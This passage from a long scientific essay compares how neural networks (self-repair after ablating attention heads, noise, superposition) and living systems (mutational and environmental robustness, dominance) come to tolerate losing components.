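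If such accidents continue at random, and the network fully recovers after each one, every division of the work becomes equally likely in the long run. The smaller component then supplies 0.25 on average, up from 0.1 at the start, but nothing pulls the network towards an even split. Dropout does, because it includes the missing components in the loss throughout training. Accidents could have a stronger effect in a real network, especially if they came so often that it never fully recovered. The example shows only that occasional broken components are not enough for the conjecture to hold.

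The conjecture does make predictions that researchers could test:

- **Components should break during training.** Copies of the model saved at short intervals should show the contribution of a head or layer collapsing and later returning. If the contributions only ever change smoothly, there is no natural dropout to reward tolerance.
- **More breakage should produce more self-repair.** Researchers could damage the weights of randomly chosen components during training and compare the result with an undamaged copy at the same loss. Raising the learning rate would be easier, but it would be a poorer test because it also adds noise of other kinds.
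- **Protection should match the damage.** The heads and layers that broke most often should have the best backups. If whole layers never fail in training, the conjecture has difficulty explaining why the model tolerates losing one.
- **Self-repair should develop after the ability it protects.** A network must be able to move names before anything can break that ability. If the backups respond as soon as the name movers begin to work, and before any accident, the response more likely comes from how the model does the task.

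The experiments described here cannot test these predictions because they ablated finished models and did not follow them through training. McGrath and colleagues left the cause open and mentioned superposition as an alternative. A year later, Rushing and Nanda still called it a mystery why self-repair occurs at all. They favoured a different idea, iterative inference, in which each layer improves on the current guess at the next token and any capable head can do work that earlier heads left undone. On that view, the backups would exist even if no component ever broke during training.

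## Genetic robustness as a side effect of coping with the environment

A system can tolerate damage it has rarely or never encountered if the same mechanism protects it from a more common problem. In the congruent account of genetic robustness, the more common problem is the environment.

The argument has two premises:

1. Environmental disturbance is frequent and costly, so selection for withstanding it is strong.
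2. The mechanisms that buffer a trait against the environment also buffer it against mutation.

If both are true, robustness to mutation can evolve even where mutation is too rare to select for it.

The first premise is hard to dispute for most organisms. In a typical trait, new mutations add only about 0.001 to 0.01 times as much variance per generation as the environment causes. If harm is proportional to variance, a mechanism that halves both variances prevents 100 to 1,000 times as much harm from the environment as from one generation's mutations. This somewhat overstates the difference, because harmful mutations can remain in a population for generations, whereas an environmental disturbance such as a hot day is brief. RNA viruses may be an exception because they mutate so often.

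The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that environmental change, random variation and mutation act through the same molecular processes. Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, traces this idea to the embryologist C. H. Waddington. It is plausible for a mutation that makes a protein slightly less stable, because heat does the same. It is less obvious for the deletion of a gene, because heat rarely removes one protein completely and leaves the rest intact.

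### RNA molecules that hold their shape

An RNA molecule is a chain of letters that folds back on itself where the letters pair up. It usually takes the shape with the lowest energy. Suppose this shape is 5 units of energy below the next-lowest one, and that warming narrows the gap by 2 units and a typical mutation by 3. The molecule would keep its shape after either disturbance, but with a gap of 1 it would lose its shape after either. Selection for a wide gap in a variable climate would therefore also protect against mutation. *In silico genetic robustness analysis of microRNA secondary structures* (Shu, Bo and colleagues, 2007) cites a computational study by Ancel and Fontana, which found that RNA shapes that withstood thermal disturbance also withstood mutation.

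Researchers could test this on natural molecules using microRNAs, which are about 22 letters long and regulate the activity of genes. Cells cut each microRNA out of a longer precursor that folds into a hairpin, and the cutting depends on that shape. Borenstein and Ruppin found in 2006 that the precursors tolerate mutation better than artificial sequences with similar hairpins, and attributed this to direct selection for robustness to mutation.

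Shu and colleagues studied 1,082 precursors in six species and reached a different conclusion. They predicted the shape of every single-letter mutant and compared each precursor with 1,000 artificial sequences that had a similar hairpin. About 73 per cent of the precursors were significantly more robust to mutation than the artificial sequences, and about 84 per cent had significantly more stable shapes, the study's measure of environmental robustness. Since 61 per cent had both properties, they suggested that robustness to mutation had evolved as a side effect of stability.

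That overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because we would expect about 61 per cent of the precursors (0.727 × 0.835) to have both properties even if the two were unrelated. The correlation of 0.40 between the properties is better evidence, and it means that each accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in the other.

The dispute depends largely on which artificial sequences serve as the reference. Against the set Borenstein and Ruppin used, most of the precursors' extra stability disappeared, leaving little environmental robustness to explain their tolerance of mutation. *Congruent evolution of genetic and environmental robustness in microRNA* (2008) favours the congruent explanation. But *Describing the structural robustness landscape of bacterial small RNAs* reports that microRNA precursors from the worm *C. elegans* are less robust than earlier studies claimed when compared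 with a reference set it describes as unbiased. It also finds that small RNAs from *E. coli* are not unusually robust to either mutation or the environment. It is therefore uncertain whether these molecules have much extra robustness for either account to explain.

### Viruses selected in the heat

In evolution experiments, researchers can compare populations that evolved with and without a disturbance, so they do not need artificial sequences as a reference. Pereira-Gómez, Domingo-Calap and Sanjuán, in *Selection for thermostability can lead to the emergence of mutational robustness*, studied Qβ, an RNA virus that infects bacteria. As Butković, González and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche*, the researchers exposed evolving populations to periodic pulses of heat and then let random mutations accumulate. These mutations did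 less harm to the heat-tolerant viruses than to the controls. This is the most direct evidence that selection for environmental robustness can produce robustness to mutation.

Not every adaptation to heat should have this effect. *Evolutionary Dynamics in the RNA Bacteriophage Qβ* describes viruses with mutations selected at high temperature. At 43.6 °C they attached to bacteria faster and produced offspring sooner, but the virus particles had become less stable in the heat. A virus that copes with heat by reproducing faster has no obvious protection against mutation.

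Butković and colleagues report further support from turnip mosaic virus, but their evidence is less convincing. They compared a strain that had adapted to one host plant with its poorly adapted ancestor, scoring each from 0 to 12 for how quickly and how often plants developed symptoms. A chemical that causes mutations significantly lowered the adapted strain's score, from 7.33 to 1.33. The ancestor's score fell from 1.17 to 0.33, which was not significant, and they concluded that the ancestor was more robust. But the adapted strain's score fell by 82 per cent and the ancestor's by 71 per cent. The ancestor infected so few of its 12 plants without the chemical that a large proportional fall was hard to detect.

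The temperature results have a similar problem. The variance between temperature treatments was 72 per cent higher for the adapted strain, but its score under standard conditions was also about six times higher, which left it more room to vary.

### Chaperones and noisy genes

Heat and mutation can both make a protein fold badly, so a chaperone that evolved to rescue heat-damaged proteins could also rescue mutant ones. The experiment described earlier, in which extra GroEL helped heavily mutated bacteria, supports this. Hsp90 is a weaker example because it did not generally buffer new mutations in yeast. Neither chaperone can replace a protein whose gene is missing.

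Random fluctuations inside the cell could play the same role as heat. In *Evolution of Robustness to Noise and Mutation in Gene Expression Dynamics*, Kaneko simulated organisms with 64 genes that switched one another on or off. Fitness depended on whether eight particular genes ended up on. In each generation, Kaneko typically kept the fittest quarter of 300 networks and changed one regulatory link in each of their offspring. He varied the amount of noise in gene activity between runs.

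The best networks reached the highest fitness at every noise level. When the noise was below a threshold, many of their mutants failed, and low-fitness networks never disappeared from the population. Above the threshold, nearly all the mutants worked.

Kaneko explains the difference by how close a working network comes to failure. With little noise, a network could succeed even if a slight deviation would have sent it to the wrong pattern of gene activity. With more noise, such networks often failed, so selection favoured those with a wider margin. With that margin, a changed link rarely made a network fail. For robustness to evolve, noise had to cause more variation among genetically identical organisms than mutation caused between different genotypes.

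For a result like this to hold generally, Kaneko requires, among other conditions, that noise and mutation have equivalent effects on the trait, which is the second premise. The simulation meets this condition, but each of its mutations changes only one link. If half of the possible links exist, as in his example of starting networks, deleting a gene would remove about 60 links at once. The simulation does not show that the evolved networks could tolerate such a loss.

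Some protection against noise is useless against gene loss. Genes act through transcripts, the RNA copies that cells use to make proteins, and the number of transcripts varies by chance. Draghi and Whitlock (2015), in *Robustness to noise in gene expression evolves despite epistatic constraints*, model a trait as the number of transcripts multiplied by the effect of each. If the average number is Y and each has effect f, then

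average trait = fY  and  variance = f²Y

To keep the average at 1, f must equal 1/Y, which makes the variance 1/Y too. The trait's standard deviation is therefore 50 per cent if the gene makes an average of 4 strong transcripts, and 10 per cent if it makes an average of 100 weak ones. In the simulations, populations evolved towards many weak transcripts. But deleting the gene reduces the trait to zero however many transcripts it made.

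### Yeast strains that lack a gene

Lehner tested whether the link extends to gene loss, using 4,656 yeast strains that each lacked a different nonessential gene. For each strain, he counted the environments in which it grew poorly and the second mutations that made it sick or killed it. He also used a measure of how much genetically identical cells of each strain differed in shape.

Strains that were sensitive to many environments also tended to be sensitive to many second mutations, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The correlation was still 0.34 after excluding treatments with chemical inhibitors, which may act much like gene deletions. Variation in cell shape was less closely correlated with the other two measures, at about 0.2 in the largest data sets.

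Lehner concludes that some genes protect yeast against mutations, environmental change and random variation alike. Chaperone genes are among those that buffer mutations in many other genes, and he thinks this buffering is most likely a by-product of protection against environmental and random variation. If so, congruence helps explain why cells survive the loss of whole genes, even though a chaperone cannot replace the missing protein.

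But general ill health could produce a similar correlation. Suppose a screen counts a strain as sick if it grows at less than half the normal rate. Suppose also that a stress and a second deletion each reduce growth by 30 per cent. A healthy strain falls to 0.7 of the normal rate and passes both tests. A strain that already grows at 0.7 falls to 0.49 and fails both, even if the gene it lacks never buffered anything. Comparing growth with the product of the separate effects would avoid this problem only if researchers did it for both the environments and the second mutations.

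### Does a varied diet protect against gene loss?

If coping with many environments makes organisms tolerant of gene loss, those that can live on more foods should survive more deletions. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* (Libiseller-Egger, Coltman and colleagues, 2020) tested this with computer models of 489 organisms: 53 strains of *E. coli* and its close relative *Shigella*, 406 strains of *Salmonella*, and 30 fungi. Each model contains the chemical reactions available to the organism, so researchers can calculate which losses would stop it from growing.

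For each model, Libiseller-Egger and colleagues estimated the probability that random mutations would prevent growth on glucose if each reaction had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. Their method includes pairs and triplets of reactions that are harmless to lose separately but lethal to lose together. These combinations made almost no difference at such a low failure rate. If m reactions are individually essential, the probability of failure is therefore close to

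1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᵐ

With 291 essential reactions, this gives 2.87 per cent, the value for most of the *E. coli* models. The researchers then counted the carbon sources, such as sugars, that each model could grow on.

Within each of the three groups, a model's probability of failure did not correlate with the number of carbon sources it could use. Most *E. coli* models had practically the same probability of failure, although the number of carbon sources they could use ranged from 167 to 186. More than half of the *Salmonella* models shared a probability of 2.61 per cent, with a range of 143 to 168 carbon sources.

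This is probably because the ability to use another food adds little to the rest of metabolism. Among the *E. coli* and *Shigella* models, each additional carbon source came with about 3.3 more reactions, and usually three of these only brought the food into the cell. They did not provide another way to make amino acids, and amino acid synthesis accounted for many more of the essential reactions than central carbon metabolism did.

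This is good evidence against the version of congruence in which a varied diet explains tolerance of gene loss. The models don't include heat or noise, so they can't test whether protection against either explains this tolerance. They also leave out gene regulation, and the analysis ignores duplicate genes for the same reaction. The bacterial strains within each group are closely related, so the 406 *Salmonella* models provide far fewer than 406 independent tests.

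### Genes needed in another environment

The food source also affects which genes seem dispensable. In one *E. coli* model, 298 reactions were essential on glucose, on glutamate or on both. Eight were essential only on glucose, and three of these were involved in transporting ammonium, which supplies nitrogen. Glutamate contains nitrogen, so a cell that feeds on it can do without ammonium. A biologist who tested these knockouts only on glutamate might wrongly infer that the cell had a backup for ammonium transport.

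Unused reactions can make a whole network look more robust than it is. The *E. coli* models contain about 2,600 reactions each, of which about 950 cannot run on the glucose medium. Some of these may reflect gaps in the models, but others process nutrients that the medium lacks. Growth at the maximum rate uses only about 500 reactions, which must include all 291 essential ones. Nearly 60 per cent of the reactions used are therefore essential, compared with 11 per cent of the full list.

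Idle genes don't need the congruent explanation, which is that genetic robustness is a side effect of coping with the environment. Two genes that have separate uses but overlap in the laboratory are harder to classify. For example, a cell might need at least one of two enzymes: A, which works below 30 °C, and B, which works above 25 °C.

| Temperature | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
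| 20 °C | Dies | Grows | Dies |
| 28 °C, in the laboratory | Grows | Grows | Dies |
| 35 °C | Grows | Dies | Dies |

At 28 °C, genes A and B are redundant, but selection keeps A because of cold weather and B because of hot weather. It would keep both even if mutations never destroyed either gene. This fits the definition of congruent robustness, because the cell copes with changing temperatures by having both enzymes.

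Such a pair also avoids the gradual decay of pure spares, because selection removes cells that have lost A or B whenever the temperature requires the missing gene. However, each gene can compensate for the loss of the other only where their temperature ranges overlap.

To recognize genetic robustness that is a side effect of coping with the environment, researchers need to repeat the single-gene deletions in different environments. Turco and colleagues pooled many yeast screens, and the results suggest that many genes that seem dispensable persist because they have their own functions, not only because they back up other genes.

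### What a correlation can show

When robustness to the environment and robustness to mutation occur together, the same mechanism may provide both, so the correlation does not show which kind selection favoured. In the experiment by Bloom and colleagues, P450 proteins that had evolved greater tolerance of mutation were also more stable. Someone who found those proteins in nature might reasonably conclude that they had evolved to withstand heat. Selection might also have favoured neither, for example if an enzyme needed a stable structure to do its ordinary work.

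The relative strength of the two pressures can make one explanation more likely. Environmental disturbance is the more likely explanation for most animals, while either is plausible for RNA viruses.

Experiments that change one pressure at a time can show whether robustness to mutation or to the environment evolves first. In *Evolution of mutational robustness in an RNA virus*, Montville, Froissart and colleagues report the co-infection experiment described earlier, in which populations of the virus Φ6 that rarely shared cells became more robust to mutation than those that often did. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* reports that, after 300 generations, viruses from both treatments survived a 45 °C heat shock equally well. Greater robustness to mutation had therefore evolved without greater tolerance of heat.

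In the follow-up experiment, *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, researchers selected 12 lineages founded by robust strains and 12 founded by fragile ones for survival at high temperature over 50 generations. Heat tolerance increased more in the robust lineages. The difference in robustness to mutation existed before the heat treatment began, but a researcher who saw only the final populations might have concluded that selection for heat tolerance had caused it.

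## Noise and superposition as causes of robustness in networks

The model that showed the hydra effect never lost a component during training, but it did face other disturbances. Each step estimated the gradient from a sample of text, so every update was partly random. If the model represents more features than it has neurons, its features also interfere with one another when several are active. Engineers sometimes add more noise on purpose. Any tolerance of lost components that comes from coping with these disturbances would be congruent.

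### Noise on activations

Take again the linear model with two identical units, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a target equal to either of them. This time training drops nothing. Instead, it adds an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1 to each unit's output. The noise that reaches the prediction has variance w₁² + w₂², so

average loss = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂²

This equals the average loss under dropout at a rate of 0.5, so the best weights are again 1/3 each, and removing one unit leaves half of the output. Noise has produced the same redundancy as dropout, although both units were present at every step.

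Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, derive the general rule that, with a linear output layer and squared error, independent noise on a hidden unit adds a penalty equal to the noise variance times the sum of the unit's squared outgoing weights. Like the dropout penalty, this favours spreading the computation over several units.

This happens only if the noise in each unit is independent. If the noise enters earlier, in an input that both units copy, both carry the same noise and the average loss becomes (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + (w₁ + w₂)². Only the total weight matters, so weights of 1/2 and 0 are as good as 1/4 and 1/4. Training on noisy inputs therefore gives much less reason to expect tolerance of lost units. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (2019) argues that training on inputs altered to mislead the network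 even harms fault tolerance, but its evidence, that such training increases overfitting, is indirect.

### Drowning out the noise

Additive noise has a fixed size, so it matters less when a unit's output is larger. Suppose a unit's output grows by a factor s and its outgoing weight shrinks by the same factor. Its contribution to the prediction, c, stays the same, but the penalty for noise falls from c² to c²/s². This rescaling doesn't reduce the penalty under dropout, because dropping a unit removes its whole contribution however large its output was.

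| Size of the two units' outputs | Best contributions under additive noise | Output after losing the first unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.98 and 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under dropout at a rate of 0.5, the best contributions are 0.33 each in every row. Under noise, an even split is still best when both outputs grow tenfold, but relying on one unit instead of two raises the average loss only from 0.005 to 0.010, compared with 0.33 to 0.50 before the outputs grew. If only the first unit's output grows, training with noise makes the network fragile, because the network does best by relying almost entirely on that unit.

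Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, observed this kind of escape in small image and speech networks. They added noise after one layer at a time and compared networks with unrestricted weights to networks with weights limited to between −1 and 1. In an image network with batch normalization, the unrestricted weights became 13 to 51 times larger on average, depending on the layer, and the network tolerated more noise. Without batch normalization, the weights were about the same size whether or not they were restricted.

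Multiplicative noise, which multiplies each activation by a random number averaging 1, should be harder to escape because it grows with the activation. In the two-unit model it imposes the same kind of penalty as dropout. But some networks with batch normalization developed a different defence, in which their noisy activations split into two groups, one near zero and the other near the standard deviation of the noise. Some layers could then withstand noise with a standard deviation of 10 billion, while accuracy on a standard image test fell by no more than 10 percentage points. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks largely lose this ability without batch normalization.

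Such a network seems to carry information in whether each unit is on or off. Multiplying a unit's output can't switch the unit on if that output is zero, and rarely switches it off if it is active. Deleting an active unit switches it off, so this defence against noise offers no obvious protection against losing a unit.

### Noise in training, deletion afterwards

Engineers studied the link between noise and deletion in the early 1990s, when they hoped to run neural networks on imprecise analogue chips. Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, trained small networks to recognize letters and to find eyes in photographs of faces. They limited the networks' natural redundancy so that it would not hide the effect of noise. During training they randomly changed each weight by up to 40 per cent of its size,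 and reduced the noise as the network improved. They then removed randomly chosen connections. Networks trained with noise tolerated the removals better than those trained without it.

*Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) describes training 35 networks for each task at each noise level. The repetition matters because chance can affect the result. The paper cites earlier evidence that a network's fault tolerance depends on the training algorithm and even on the network's initial state.

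Because the noise was proportional to each weight, enlarging the weights would not have reduced its relative effect. The result is good evidence for a congruent origin, since the noise in training changed connections by at most 40 per cent, whereas the test removed them completely. The pressure towards robustness was probably mild, however. In the linear model, uniform noise of up to 40 per cent has a variance of 0.4²/3, or about 0.053, which imposes the same penalty as dropping about 5 per cent of the connections. Removing scattered connections is also less drastic than removing a unit, which removes all of that unit's connections.

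In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, Judd and Munro used a harsher disturbance, in which units sometimes misfired and reversed the sign of their output. Their networks had to pass a symbol through a layer of these units. Networks trained with more frequent misfires coped better with misfires afterwards, and their internal codes for different symbols became easier to tell apart. Ordinary training separated the codes less well.

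Judd and Munro say that this training also protects against the permanent failure of a unit. The experiments they describe tested misfires, but the claim is plausible because losing a unit changes the total less than reversing its output does. If ten units each add 1 in favour of an answer, losing one lowers the total to 9, while reversing one lowers it to 8.

The pattern of misfires also affected the form of the redundancy. In one experiment, at most one unit could misfire in each half of a six-unit layer. The network shown stored three copies of the information in each half and needed an extra layer of reliable units to decode them. Noise can therefore produce literal copies, at least when errors follow a pattern that copying handles well.

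A network trained to tolerate one level of noise may tolerate other levels less well. *Layerwise Noise Maximisation to Train Low-Energy Deep Neural Networks* (2019) trained image networks while introducing errors into their stored weights. When the error rate in training was high enough, the finished networks performed best at that same rate and worse with fewer errors. Training at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, however, improved accuracy at every rate tested. If training can fit a network so closely to one level of noise, its tolerance of losing a component completely needs a separate test.

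Modern studies often measure how noise changes a network without deleting any part of it. Poole and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 1,200 hidden units on handwritten digits. The network trained without noise made 154 errors, compared with 110 for dropout and 85 for additive noise. Every type of noise made the units' activity less correlated and spread information more evenly.

Spreading a computation evenly across neurons does seem to help a network tolerate losing some of them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) deleted neurons from the first hidden layer of a trained network. Circuits that relied fairly equally on many neurons tolerated this better than circuits that relied on a few neurons with large outgoing weights. A constraint that kept the outgoing weights similar in size gave the same tolerance of random deletion as a learning rule that evened them out. This suggests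 that noise could make a network tolerate deletion if it also evens out the weights, but the result concerns a single network. Like the dropout experiments, it does not distinguish redundancy from self-repair.

### Noisy gradients and flat minima

Sampling the training data makes random changes to the weights themselves. A minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. It is flat if small changes barely raise the loss and sharp if they raise it a lot. Frequent random changes should favour flat minima, as in survival of the flattest.

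The size of the training steps also limits how sharply curved a minimum training can settle in. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A gradient step of size η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weights farther from it than before. With a step size of 0.1, training cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 20.

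In experiments, training on small batches, which makes the gradient noisier, has generally ended in flatter minima than training on large batches. *Harnessing the Power of Noise* (2024), a survey, describes this noise as critical for selecting good solutions. Researchers still dispute how to measure flatness and how much it explains.

A network at a flat minimum need not be robust to losing a unit. Suppose a network has two units, each with an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v, so that each contributes uv to the output, and the two contributions should add up to 1. In the first network, both of the first unit's weights are 1 and both of the second's are 0. In the second network, all four weights are about 0.707, so each unit contributes a half. Adding independent noise with variance 0.01 to every weight raises the average squared error by 0.0202 in both networks, so their minima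 are equally flat. Removing the first unit raises the squared error to 1 in the first network but only to 0.25 in the second.

A preference for flat minima would therefore not lead this network to divide the work evenly. It could have more effect in deeper networks. If each contribution is the product of three weights instead of two, small noise raises the error about 21 per cent less when the units share the work.

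Networks that tolerate deletion equally well can also differ in measured flatness. A unit with weights of 10 and 0.1 contributes as much as one with weights of 1 and 1, so deleting either does the same harm. But small changes of the same size to the weights raise the error about 50 times as much in the unit with unequal weights.

Removing an attention head is an even larger step away from the minimum. If the loss rises with the square of the change, and removing a head raises the loss by 1, then changing that head's output by 1 per cent raises it by only 0.0001. The minimum can therefore look flat even when the head is indispensable. Gradient noise may still contribute to robustness, but a flat minimum does not by itself explain why later heads contribute more after an ablation.

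### Features that share neurons

McGrath and colleagues mention superposition only as an alternative that others had suggested, and do not describe how it would produce self-repair. A feature is a property of the input, such as the language of a text, that the network represents as a direction, or pattern of activity across neurons. When there are more features than neurons, the directions overlap, and a layer that reads one feature also picks up traces of others, which is called interference. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) notes that changing one feature can therefore change the influence of others that overlap with it.

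Four neurons are enough to show how this affects the loss of a part. Let four features have these patterns:

- A: ½, ½, ½, ½
- B: ½, −½, ½, −½
- C: ½, ½, −½, −½
- D: ½, −½, −½, ½

A later layer reads feature A by multiplying each neuron's activity by ½ and adding the results. In the intact network, this gives 1 when A is active and 0 when it is not, because the contributions of the other features cancel. Deleting a neuron disrupts this cancellation.

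| Active features | Reading of A, intact | After losing neuron 1 | After losing neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A, B, C and D | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Losing one neuron cuts A's own signal to 3/4. If B is active, it also adds or subtracts 1/4, which can hide the damage or double it. When all four features are active, their patterns cancel everywhere except in neuron 1, so losing that neuron destroys the entire signal. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) similarly proposes that ablating a neuron does harm both by removing information and by adding noise.

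If each feature had its own neuron, losing a neuron would destroy one feature and leave the others intact. Sharing neurons spreads the risk when few features are active at once, but it can increase the damage when many are. Superposition works best for features that seldom occur together, so the less harmful outcome is more likely.

The case that superposition causes robustness is stronger if networks learn to correct interference. Four features can fit into four neurons without overlapping, but a fifth of the same strength must overlap with at least one of them by ½ or more. The intact network would then have to correct interference twice as large as the ¼ that losing a neuron can add. Suppose a later unit switches fully on when the reading of A exceeds 0.6. The fifth feature's interference of ½ would not switch it on, and it would also give the right answer in six of the eight damaged cases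 in the table.

This would be congruent robustness, with interference playing the role that random fluctuations play in a cell. But the unit can correct a reading only if enough of the signal survives, and ablating the head that writes feature A reduces the reading to 0. Superposition therefore better explains how a network survives losing a neuron than how it survives losing a head or layer, which is where researchers found the hydra effect.

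### Do language models correct interference?

In theory, a network that computes with features in superposition must suppress interference while staying sensitive to the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six language models. They pushed the residual stream in various directions at an early layer and found that small pushes had almost no effect on it near the end of the model.

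They then compared pushes towards one likely feature, such as gender or wealth, with pushes split between two. They fitted an exponent to the results, which should be 2 if only the overall size of a push matters and higher if the model responds more to single features than to mixtures. For likely features in Gemma-2-9B the median exponent was 2.3, while random directions gave about 2. The results for likely features were similar in the other five models.

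An exponent of 2.3 means that an evenly split push must be only about 5 per cent larger to have the same effect. The true difference may be greater, because the researchers had to estimate the feature directions. In a small network whose features they knew, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the resistance to small pushes might reflect a more general learned robustness rather than error correction. Their results also do not suggest that the models would replace a missing feature. The models were most sensitive to pushes along likely feature directions, and ablating a name mover changes the signal along a direction the model uses.

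Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found another kind of correction, which occurs when no component is missing. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of consecutive layers was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. In one model, this pattern was absent after 5 per cent of training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent, so it is learned.

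The next layer also adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output, which could look like self-repair. If one layer adds 1 to a logit and the next subtracts 0.3 in response, removing the first layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.7 instead of 1.

However, Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and suggest that these models' use of dropout may be the reason. GPT-2 shows strong self-repair, so self-repair does not require this kind of correction between neighbouring layers. The pattern is not direct evidence of superposition either. A layer might reverse an earlier output because that output is wrong in context, which is close to Patrawala and colleagues' interpretation.

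Ahmad and colleagues come closer to testing whether overlap explains self-repair. They compared the direction in which a component writes to the residual stream with the weights that later components use to read from it. Later components tended to respond more strongly to a change in the signal when these were more closely aligned, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in four models.

If these overlaps were accidental, we would expect later components to reinforce the signal about as often as they opposed it. Of the 68 components with a reliable response, 52 opposed it and 16 reinforced it. This suggests that training shaped the connections for a purpose, but the proportion may differ elsewhere because the researchers selected components whose weights promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity.

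None of these studies directly tests whether superposition causes self-repair. To do so, researchers would need to train similar models with different amounts of superposition, ablate the same kinds of attention head in each, and measure how much later components compensate.

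## Genetic robustness as a consequence of how the function works

Biologists have worked out the intrinsic explanation of robustness most fully for dominance, the subject on which Fisher, Haldane and Wright first disagreed.

### The dispute over dominance

Most plants and animals carry two copies of each gene. An organism with one normal and one mutant copy is a heterozygote. If it looks normal, the normal copy is dominant and the mutation is recessive. For all seven traits that Gregor Mendel studied in peas, one version of the gene was completely dominant. According to the University of British Columbia's *The Debate over Dominance*, new mutations that reduce fitness also tend to be partly or fully recessive.

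Fisher argued in 1928 that the tendency of harmful mutations to be recessive had evolved. He thought selection would favour modifiers, genes elsewhere in the genome that made heterozygotes more like normal organisms. Wright replied that heterozygotes for a harmful mutation are rare, so a modifier's advantage is only about as large as the mutation rate, and almost any other effect of the modifier would outweigh it. Fisher accepted that the advantage was tiny but thought that selection had had enough time to act on it.

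Wright explained dominance by proposing that most genes act through catalysts and that most mutations inactivate the gene. Beyond a certain point, extra catalyst adds little to the result, so half the normal amount works nearly as well as the full amount. Haldane thought that selection had favoured genes that make more enzyme than an organism usually needs, as a safety margin for unusual conditions. A heterozygote, with one working copy, would therefore have enough enzyme in ordinary conditions. If Haldane was right, dominance should weaken in the unusual conditions.

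### Ten enzymes in a row

Kacser and Burns (1981) gave Wright's idea a mathematical basis in *The Molecular Basis of Dominance*. They started from the fact that enzymes in a cell work in sequence, each acting on what the previous one has made.

Suppose that a chain of n enzymes converts a substance with concentration S₀ into a product with concentration Sₙ. In the simplest version, each reaction is reversible and runs at a rate proportional to the enzyme's activity, e, and to the drop in concentration across the step:

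rate of step i = eᵢ(Sᵢ₋₁ − Sᵢ)

Once the concentrations stop changing, every step runs at the same rate, the flux J. The drop across step i is therefore J/eᵢ. The separate drops must add up to the total drop, S₀ − Sₙ, which gives

J = (S₀ − Sₙ) / (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + … + 1/eₙ)

If there are ten enzymes with an activity of 1 each, the sum in the denominator is 10. Halving one enzyme's activity raises the sum to 11, so the flux falls to 10/11, or 91 per cent, of its original value. The substance the weakened enzyme works on accumulates, which makes the drop across its step 1.8 times as large. This keeps the enzyme running almost as fast as before, so the cell needs no mechanism for detecting the damage.

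| Activity left at one of the ten steps | Flux left |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 9 per cent |
| None | None |

Only the last row applies to component loss. Dominance means that a cell tolerates having half the usual dose of an enzyme. If the cell loses the enzyme completely, the chain stops, however many other enzymes it contains. This happens when researchers delete the enzyme's gene from yeast with a single set of chromosomes. Wright's argument therefore can't explain by itself why so many knockouts are harmless.

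### A second route

To survive the complete loss of an enzyme, the cell needs another way to carry out the missing step. The model adds the activities of two enzymes that catalyse the same step. If each supplies half of the activity, losing one leaves 91 per cent of the flux. If one supplies 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, losing the main enzyme still leaves 53 per cent, so a weak alternative can be quite a good backup. But the shape of the curve does not explain why the cell has the alternative, which may be a duplicate gene or an enzyme with another function.

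Gene regulation offers similar examples. A gene often has several nearby binding sites for the same regulatory protein, and Payne and Wagner report that beyond a threshold, additional sites have no effect on the gene's activity. When researchers deleted all but one of the binding sites for the protein Sp1 near the mouse HTF9 genes, the activity of those genes did not change. The sites work side by side and their combined effect levels off, so the system tolerates the complete loss of most of them.

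Selection may still have kept the second route because the route itself was useful. The fruit-fly gene *snail* has two enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch it on, and the gene keeps its normal pattern of activity in the embryo when either one is deleted. When researchers reduced the amount of a protein that activates *snail*, embryos with both enhancers still produced the normal pattern, but those with only one produced erratic ones. If the amount of this protein also varies in nature, selection could have preserved both enhancers to cope with that variation. The tolerance of deletion would then be congruent, even though it depends on the same levelling off.

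### Is dominance inevitable?

Kacser and Burns argued that dominance needs no evolutionary explanation because it follows from how enzymes work in chains. Critics have questioned both the chemistry and whether the conclusion follows from it.

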